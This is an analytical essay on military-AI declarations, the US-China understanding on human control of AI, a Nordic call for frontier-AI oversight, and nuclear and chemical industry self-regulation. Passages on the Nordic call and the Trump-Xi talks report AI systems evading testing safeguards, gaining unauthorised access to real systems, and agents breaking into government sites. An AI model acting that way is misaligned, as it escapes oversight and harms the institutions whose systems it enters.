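Brekelmans said at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries go ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two rival armies must each choose between testing a new targeting system for a year and using it at once. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both test and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Each army therefore does better by rushing, whether its rival tests (4 rather than 3) or rushes (2 rather than 1). So both rush and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

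The example assumes that rushing does an army no harm. If an untested system sometimes fails in battle or hits the army's own troops, and this lowers the army's payoff by 2 on average, then rushing yields only 2 against a rival that tests and 0 against one that rushes. Testing is then the better choice in both cases, so there is no dilemma. Brekelmans's description therefore fits measures that mainly slow an army down or reveal its secrets, such as facility visits, better than measures that make weapons more reliable.

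The dilemma also doesn't explain the list of signatories very well. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and South Korea, which faces North Korea, both signed, although they have more to lose by limiting themselves than most countries do. The dilemma already existed in 2024, so it can explain the fall in the number of signatories only if governments had become more worried about their rivals. Brekelmans did say that Russia and China were moving very fast, but he thought their speed also made work on responsible use more urgent, and the Netherlands signed.

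### Evidence of changes in practice

The declarations have led to much further discussion. The US State Department began work on implementing the American declaration with 45 other states, according to its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Governments at The Hague agreed to set up a Global Commission on military AI, whose report recommended that armies consider responsible use from the earliest planning stages. The A Coruña text includes the same idea. The UN General Assembly has also passed two resolutions on military AI.

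There is much less evidence that armies have changed what they do. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) described the first summit's new commission and the range of people who attended. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) described the second summit in similar terms, including its 47 breakout sessions. Neither government named an army that had delayed, altered or cancelled a system. In 2026, three years after the first summit, the endorsers wrote that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization", which suggests that many of them had not yet taken those steps.

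Some commitments in the texts were not new to the endorsers. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires most of the states on the Spanish list to review the legality of new weapons. For them, a promise to conduct legal reviews has no depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, though lawyers may take it as a reminder that the duty covers software. Audit trails and incident reports would require more new work. Armies rarely publish such records, so an outsider can't easily distinguish symbolic adoption from real changes that an army keeps secret.

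The standing of the American declaration is also unclear. The Trump administration doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. In April 2025 an Air Force Reserve website still carried Vergun's article about it, under a notice that officials had reviewed the site and removed material conflicting with the president's orders. This is weak evidence of support, because the reviewers may have had no instructions about military AI. The administration's refusal at A Coruña is better evidence of its attitude to such texts, though an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping separately addresses human control of military AI.

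### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call that dealt with AI companies instead of armies. Neither country has a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest capability available. The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three requests:

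- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

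According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The signatories did not define the thresholds, which governments would have to negotiate later.

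Most of the leaders were calling for limits that would fall mainly on companies in other countries, so they gave up little by signing. But their distance from the industry makes it harder to accuse them of trying to hold back their own companies' rivals. They did have an interest of their own, since they also asked that countries in every region get access to scientific expertise and that safety measures not widen the gap in who benefits from AI.

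Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the call too hesitant. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the American government could already enforce European rules and laws against computer attacks, according to Cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted prison for company leaders or fines in the billions for their companies. His objection applies most strongly to the European Commission, which has legal powers over companies that sell AI in Europe. Kenya and Moldova have much less leverage over a company in California, so a joint call may be one of the few ways they can influence it.

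Within weeks, on 9 November, ten AI companies signed a related declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", with Finland, Norway, Bahrain, Canada, France and the Netherlands. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

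The September call also provides some evidence about the absences at A Coruña. Estonia and Latvia, which are missing from the Spanish list, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call although the United States had not and many of the companies the call would affect are American. Governments that mainly feared displeasing Washington would have had more reason to avoid this call than the military one. Both countries had left the landmine ban the previous December to give their forces more freedom, and the September call placed no demands on their armies. Military caution therefore seems to explain their absence better than deference to Washington does, but not completely, because Finland also left the landmine ban and still endorsed the A Coruña text.

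### The motives behind the endorsements

Many governments probably endorsed the declarations because others were watching. The list of endorsers is public but a government's testing procedures are not, so endorsement is an easy way to win approval. A more specific text drew fewer signatures, which fits this explanation. Some governments that had been willing to make a general statement became reluctant once it involved money and paperwork. But their refusals also suggest that they took endorsement seriously, since a government that planned to ignore the text would have had little reason to care how specific it was. At least some of them seem to have expected to be asked about it later.

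There is little direct evidence of a change in *private reasoning*. No published internal document shows a defence ministry changing its view of military AI because of the summits. The Finnish and Norwegian call fits Checkel's conditions for persuasion better, because the problem was new and some of the warnings came from experts. Støre said that concerns from AI company representatives had prompted the call, and its text refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These reasons are based on evidence, but Støre gave them in public, where a politician would be likely to offer such reasons whatever his motives.

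The summits are an unusually good test of whether governments were following one actor, because China left before the second text and the United States before the third. The number of endorsers stayed at about 60 after China left and fell sharply after the United States did. The fall could mean that the American example mattered more, but the hosts made the text more specific at the same time, most American allies stayed, and the Paris statement had kept its support without the United States. Identification with the United States, if it played a part, probably influenced only a few governments.

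*Rewards and threats* explain little about which governments endorsed the declarations. Israel and Ukraine both received large amounts of American military aid in 2023, yet neither was among the first to endorse the American declaration. DailyAI attributed this to both countries' use of AI in their wars. Delegates at A Coruña spoke of uncertainty about relations with Washington, but none reported an American threat. The Dutch and South Korean governments had a small commercial interest in holding the summits, where companies could exhibit their products, but this gave other governments no reason to sign.

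## The United States and China on human control of military AI

Neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña text in February 2026. Nine months later, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved when armies use AI, a principle common to all the summit texts. The two countries lead the world in AI and neither can easily force the other to do anything, so if they have set a norm, they set it together as rivals of similar rank.

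### Human control of nuclear weapons

The idea of keeping humans in control of military AI began with nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers the steps that inform the decision as well as the final order. A president with a few minutes to respond to an attack depends on being told that missiles are coming, and if software alone makes that judgement, he has much less left to decide.

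American officials then asked China and Russia, the other two recognised nuclear powers, to match the commitment. Paul Dean, a State Department official, did so publicly in May 2024. China was slow to respond. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* describes China's "longstanding resistance to nuclear arms talks", which Washington had been trying to overcome for months. Official talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled. The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions.

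The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed and Russia 1,710, so China had reason to avoid talks that might limit its build-up. China also had its own norm to promote. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 its officials were urging the other nuclear powers to promise the same. The United States declined to do so while asking China to commit to human control over nuclear weapons. China's reluctance probably had little to do with wanting a computer to launch its missiles.

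Some of the discussion was unofficial, between academics and retired officials who could speak freely because they could not commit their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its best-known participants were John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Such meetings come close to Checkel's conditions for persuasion, since they are small and private and the participants have standing at home. The argument could have reached Beijing through them, but nobody has shown that they changed the mind of Xi or any of his advisers. In separate semi-official exchanges on nuclear weapons, the Chinese academics seemed to be defending their position rather than reconsidering it. They told the Americans that China's policies had not changed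 and called Western assessments "exaggerations".

Presidents Biden and Xi reached the agreement themselves in Lima in November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary included the same point. Two months earlier, China had declined to join 61 other countries in endorsing the Seoul summit's Blueprint, which contained a similar limit. Xi was thus willing to affirm with an American president a principle that China had not endorsed in a larger group, although China may have refused the Blueprint because of its other provisions.

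The Lima statement was narrower than the 2022 statement. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make that decision, so either country could let AI interpret its radar and satellite data without breaking its commitment. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

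### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI. According to a Fudan University analysis citing The Wall Street Journal, the two sides had narrowed the agenda to three risks before the meeting. One was that AI systems might fail unexpectedly or escape control.

Xi visited Washington in September. Lawmakers and AI executives wanted Trump to use the visit to pursue a safety framework, but Trump wrote before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

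The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold the next round of their dialogue by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. None of these agreements limited what either side could build or use. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, pointed out that most governments have no department for AI, so it isn't obvious whom to call about an incident (ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*).

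On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent set out the American aims for the dialogue. He hoped the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So each side arrived with a phrase about human control that it had already used in public. Agreement on a general principle is therefore plausible, but each leader could also have repeated his own phrase and assumed the other agreed with him.

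### Comparing the American and Chinese accounts

Bessent described the agreement on the American television channel CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. His most specific words appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account comes from the state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff (2026) quotes in English.

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
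|---|---|---|
| Who took the position | Trump and Xi "agreed" | Xi told Trump what the two countries should do |
| What it covers | "any military decisions that SI makes" | "security risks associated with AI" |
| What humans must do | "always be involved" | Ensure that AI "remains under human control" |
| What it rules out | AI acting autonomously in "major military actions" | No particular act |

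"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

Xinhua's sentence doesn't mention armies or weapons, and it doesn't report that Trump accepted anything. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated it in much the same words, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* gives almost the same wording in its summary of the Chinese readout, which also covers Xi's remarks on Taiwan and trade. Xi had said nearly the same thing in September, before any agreement on military decisions.

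China's version is compatible with Bessent's, because a country that keeps all AI under human control must also keep its military AI under human control. But when Biden and Xi reached their understanding in 2024, the Chinese summary repeated the specific point about nuclear weapons. The lack of a similarly specific point this time suggests either that Xi agreed to less than Bessent reported or that his government preferred not to publish what he had agreed to.

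American accounts of what Xi accepted also call for caution. After the September summit, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’* reports that Trump's evidence was that Xi "seemed to like" it. Two months later, Chinese officials were still writing "AI". The administration may have counted politeness as agreement then, and could have done so again in Shenzhen.

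Bessent did not make clear whether the United States and China had written down any way of carrying out their agreement on human control of military AI (Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did produce a written declaration in Shenzhen that day. Its four parts, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, cover strategic stability, international security, petroleum supplies and reform of the UN, and none is about AI.

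### What the agreement leaves undefined

In one interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that would restrict an army very differently. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Suppose a warship's computer detects forty incoming drones and shoots them down without human approval. This breaks the agreement under the first description, because the computer made forty military decisions. It probably doesn't under the other two, because defending one ship is hardly a major operation. Now suppose a president approves an air campaign, and software then chooses every target for a month. The third description allows this because a human launched the campaign, but the second seems to forbid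 it. Neither government has said what counts as a major action, so both could claim to have kept the agreement in either case.

The word "involved" is just as vague. A commander might choose the target herself, approve a target that software recommends, watch the system with the power to stop it, or only set its rules before the battle. She is involved in each case, but her influence over who dies varies greatly. Her approval may also mean little if she has ten seconds for each target and no other source of information. The 2023 American declaration called for a responsible chain of command, which at least points to somebody who must answer for the result.

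Nobody has described how the agreement between Trump and Xi would be monitored. Someone inspecting a missile battery could not tell whether a human normally approves its strikes, because changing a software setting might be enough to remove the human. Records of who approved each strike would help, but armies would be unlikely to show these to their main rival. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed some minimal safeguards would be good, but when the interviewer asked what these might be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions.

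### Bessent's claim about competition

Bessent said that requiring human approval before a major operation had "nothing to do with competition". That is reasonable for the narrowest requirement he described, because governments usually plan large operations for days or weeks, and waiting for a leader's approval adds almost no delay. It is much less convincing for defence against drones or missiles, where a person who takes thirty seconds to approve a shot may lose to a machine that takes one second. An army that keeps humans in those decisions has to worry about whether its rival does the same.

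The administration's other actions that week were openly competitive. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in third countries (The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*). Bessent's Treasury directed and wrote the rules with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the interview where he announced the agreement, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the United States "must stay ahead".

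Two countries can compete to build the best systems and still agree on who may order an attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline while building missiles. But Xi seems to separate competition from safety less clearly than Bessent does. In September he asked that the two countries draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". Chip restrictions clearly guard against China, so Chinese officials may find it harder to trust an American safety proposal made in the same week.

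Less than a week after the September summit, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The plan shows that the administration wants more autonomy in the smaller actions that the agreement may leave out. It isn't evidence that the United States will break the agreement, because the command could still require a person to approve every attack, and its drones might never take part in any action that counts as major.

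In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that offer a stricter alternative. They are intended to preserve human accountability and judgement as the military adopts AI, but Congress has passed neither. If the administration supported them, it would accept a limit that American courts and lawmakers could examine, whatever China did.

### Why the two leaders might have agreed

Fear of losing control of AI is one possible motive, and it would count as a change in *private reasoning*. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks in September reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. There was good reason for concern because, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government sites that summer, and similar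 reports about other laboratories followed.

But this evidence of Chinese fear comes from an American, and Trump's own statements are inconsistent. He told NBC he was concerned, but he had earlier dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax" (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). A frightened leader would probably have asked what the safeguards were. The incidents also involved companies' software on the internet, so they explain Xi's broad statement about AI better than Bessent's specific one about armies.

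The evidence of a wish to look like a responsible great power is stronger for China than for the United States. Xi said in Washington that both countries were leading nations in AI, with the "capability and responsibility" to manage it. Johnston found that a similar concern for China's image helped bring it into the nuclear test ban. A statement with the American president also gives China a status it couldn't have had at A Coruña, where it would have been one of dozens of signatories. On the American side, Bessent also appealed to the idea of great-power responsibility when he spoke of "the responsibilities of leadership".

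Trump seems less interested in that kind of approval. In Shenzhen he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. But back in Washington he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", as lawmakers and executives had been asking. The differences between the American and Chinese accounts therefore fit their audiences. Bessent presented a concrete safety achievement to Americans, while China told a wider audience that it stood for human control of AI in general.

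Both motives were easier to act on because the agreement required so little of either government. No president wants a computer to start a war without him, and a leader who has concentrated as much power as Xi has even less reason to give up that decision. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use or launch major operations has almost no depth today, because it barely changes what states would do anyway. It could gain depth if faster weapons made human approval a serious handicap. For now, the leaders have not defined the parts of the agreement that would restrict an army.

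The nuclear version of the norm spread from the United States and its two allies to China, but there is no sign that China adopted it because it admired them. China resisted for two years, then agreed at a summit where it and the United States met as equals. The norm also outlasted the presidency of Biden, who had negotiated it. Trump turned down the Paris and A Coruña texts, but if Bessent's account is accurate, he extended Biden's understanding with Xi from nuclear weapons to military action in general.

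*Rewards and threats* played at most an indirect part. China got no relief on chips in return, and Greer had said in September that these "crown jewels" were not part of the negotiations. But the two governments were protecting a trade truce due to expire in January and working out tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so both needed the summit to go well. They could agree on a sentence about human control, with no definitions and no inspectors, without giving up anything they were still bargaining over.

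## Industry self-regulation among nuclear operators and chemical makers

American nuclear power companies have let their peers inspect them since the early 1980s, although no law requires it. Chemical companies also wrote their own safety rules in that decade, but for years they let each company assess its own compliance. Each industry acted after a disaster had turned the public against all of its companies. Nash observed that trade associations usually impose environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments distrust.

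### Inspection by peers

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government ones. Two months later the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) described how the institute worked and examined it as a possible model for oil companies.

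The institute inspects each nuclear site every two years with a team of about twenty people. A third are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their findings. Only the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive see the results. The institute shares useful lessons with the rest of the industry through a private website, after removing the plant's name.

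The institute also grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president shows the chief executives (26 by 2011) every plant's grade in a private room. About 40 per cent of plants get a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent get a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade to the others on the spot. At dinner the institute congratulates only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. Another executive said the system gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

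The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reviews the grades at least once a year and charges the best plants less. Membership in the institute is legally voluntary but very hard to give up, and no utility has ever left. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would risk losing its cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also inspects plants itself. It meets the institute four times a year, and the institute tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

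American utilities could be this frank with each other because they were barely rivals. When they founded the institute, a utility usually had a monopoly in its territory, and a state commission set its prices. A company in Pennsylvania that admitted its operators had mishandled a control rod would not lose customers to one in Illinois. If it kept quiet, operators at another plant might make the same mistake, and an accident anywhere could lead the government to close plants everywhere. Joseph Rees's book about the institute describes this position in its title, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

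King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that Rees concluded the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The oil spill commission also thought it had helped, and reported that plants now had far fewer emergency shutdowns and about a sixth of the rate of radiation accidents they had in the 1980s. But every operator belongs to the institute, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The industry clearly became safer, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement the institute caused.

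### The shutdown at Peach Bottom

The best-known test of the institute's power came at Peach Bottom, a plant that Philadelphia Electric operated in Pennsylvania. The oil spill commission describes it as the moment when the industry learned that the institute had "a great deal of clout". A letter that the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's board on 11 January 1988 is less flattering. Austin (1988), one of the utility's senior executives, forwarded it to the NRC.

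Pate's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". The inspectors had listed 431 shortfalls, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. Pate sent a team back to check on progress and met privately with the two top executives. In November 1986 the NRC's chairman also met privately with the chief executive to express concern. The insurer had been entitled to the institute's reports on the plant since 1984. After two years of inspections and private meetings, the grade had improved to a 4.

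On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because it had learned that operators were sleeping on shift. Its informants were contract engineers the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. They had first told the company's managers, without success. The utility then investigated and collected allegations that essentially all the control-room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

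Pate's own chronology suggests that the engineers prompted the shutdown, although the oil spill commission attributed it to the institute's concerns. Peach Bottom also ran for more than a year after receiving a grade of 5, which the commission says triggers a shutdown. The institute's low grades, letters and private meetings had not persuaded the chief executive that his company had a problem. In October 1987, with the plant closed and its grade back at 5, he asked the inspectors why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

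The institute had more influence after the shutdown. An industry panel it set up criticised the utility's recovery plan, and Pate asked the utility to send his letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's other owners. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. By then, though, the utility needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, so it could no longer ignore what its peers thought.

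### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry also hoped to head off government regulation, as Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

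The association required all of its roughly 180 member companies to accept Responsible Care. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred recommended practices for running plants, preventing pollution, dealing with neighbours and handling products. The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

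Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish each other.

Despite these loose requirements, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of the programme by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

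### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could test the programme because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a trade association. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care, and 160 did in 1996. Most of these participants were large, and together they owned about a third of the facilities.

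To compare different chemicals, King and Lenox divided the amount of each one a plant released by its reporting threshold, the smallest spill that must be reported to the authorities, and added the results. Suppose a plant releases 10 pounds of a poison with a threshold of one pound, and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a threshold of 5,000 pounds. Its score is 10 + 1 = 11. If the score falls to 9 the next year, the plant has improved by 20 per cent, which is the drop of 2 divided by the two-year average of 10. They also compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business, because a large pesticide factory might otherwise look badly run even if it was typical for its size and industry.

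Larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names they recognised. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990.

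The evidence that members improved more slowly than nonmembers is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test could use only companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the founding members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

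King and Lenox thought some companies had used Responsible Care as cover. After an accident, a member could point to its membership as proof that it took safety seriously, and outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. They also suggested, more generously, that the programme might have led campaigners and customers to look more closely at the companies outside it.

Companies chose whether to join, so any comparison between members and non-members is open to doubt. A company that expected trouble over its emissions might join for protection and then do badly for reasons unrelated to membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join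 but should not otherwise affect the outcome. For each plant, they based these variables on the company's other plants. If a company joins because regulators are pursuing its plant in Texas, its plant in Ohio enters the programme for a reason unrelated to the Ohio plant's emissions.

The improved method still produced an unfavourable result for the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list the study alongside King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counter-productive. The result depends on the assumption that a company's other plants provide no further information about the plant being studied. If a company with one dirty factory tends to be careless everywhere, the method will wrongly attribute some of the effect of that carelessness to membership.

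The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* and found that membership did improve safety. One explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's property, injures its workers and appears on the news, while few people notice when a company fails to reduce its emissions.

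The association later tightened the programme. In 2002 one of its defenders told a student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside checks (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 members needed certification from an outside auditor. King claimed some credit in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal report that said his work with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

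But a change in the rules doesn't prove that companies polluted less. Emissions were already falling, so a fair test would compare how fast they fell at members' plants and at other chemical plants after 2005. Even then, it would be hard to separate the auditors' influence from that of the new management system, introduced only a few years earlier. In 2011 the oil spill commission credited the programme's success more to peer pressure at industry meetings than to formal penalties, but it cited no emissions figures.

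### Early and late joiners

An average for all members can hide a difference between those that join early and those that join later. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, looked for such a difference in the Climate Challenge programme, under which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The utilities' trade association helped create the programme and openly hoped it would make legislation unnecessary. Each company set its own target for 2000, reported its progress every year, and could miss the target or leave without penalty.

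The study covered 132 large utilities, which produced 61 per cent of the country's electricity. Early joiners were those that signed up at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after more than a year of helping to negotiate the rules. Late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998. Only 18 of the programme's 124 agreements date from that later period, although one agreement could cover several utilities.

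Early joiners faced more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they depended more on regulators for permission to raise prices or open plants. They were also more visible and had closer ties to the trade association. Many had already invested in pollution controls and wanted official credit for their reductions in case the government later imposed limits.

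Late joiners had invested less and faced less political pressure than early ones, but staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Joining late also carried little risk, because a newcomer that did nothing was unlikely to spoil a programme that already looked successful. In October 1996 the department announced that members had promised to cut, avoid or absorb more than 44 million metric tons of carbon equivalent by 2000.

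Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, and then compared carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Early joiners reduced their emissions more than non-participants did. Neither late joiners nor participants as a whole differed significantly from non-participants.

The late joiners fit Finnemore and Sikkink's account, in which actors that adopt a norm during a cascade mainly want legitimacy. The early joiners fit it less well, because they faced the strongest pressure and yet did the most to cut emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho pointed out that a utility that only wanted to cut its emissions could have done so without joining a programme. The early joiners seem to have wanted recognition too, and people who could check on them were watching. They had started investing before the programme began, so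 they may already have been planning the cuts, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would suspect. The statistical model is meant to correct for this, but it can only account for differences that were measured.

A similar pattern appeared in WasteWise, a voluntary waste-reduction programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran for businesses and other organisations. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) reports that only about 20 per cent of partners reported their results in 1999, and that the EPA had not dropped any partner for failing to do so. Partners that joined late were less likely to follow through. The timing of a company's promise, including an AI company's, may therefore be a clue to its intentions.

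### What explains the contrast

The nuclear institute and Responsible Care differed in almost every respect that might matter. Adding the Climate Challenge programme makes the comparison more useful because many of its members, like the nuclear institute's, were in the electricity business.

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before outside certification | Climate Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
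| Size | 26 utilities by 2011 | About 180 companies | 124 agreements |
| Competition for customers | Little at first | Strong | Little |
| Who checked performance | Inspectors on site | Each company | Each company, with a government review of its report |
| How visible failure was | High for a major accident | High for accidents, low for emissions | Low |
| Penalties | Poor grades, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Expulsion was possible but never used | None |
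| Government's role | The NRC could close a plant | The EPA regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes | The department had agreed not to penalise anyone |

Weak competition best explains the utilities' willingness to share their failures. A chemical company that finds a cleaner and cheaper process may prefer to keep it secret. But weak competition is not enough to make self-regulation work, because utilities in the Climate Challenge programme also rarely competed for customers, and as a group they did no better than non-participants. The nuclear institute also kept its inspections and grades after some states opened their electricity markets, although by then its members had long been used to them.

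Peer pressure can't explain the difference by itself, because both industries used it. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year where stronger companies could pressure weaker ones, and it regarded shaming as its most effective tool. The difference was in the information executives saw. Nuclear executives saw grades based on weeks of inspection by people who ran similar plants, while chemical executives saw what each company had said about itself. Having fewer members probably made shame stronger in the nuclear industry, but the cases here can't isolate that effect, because none combines few members with strong competition or with no inspections.

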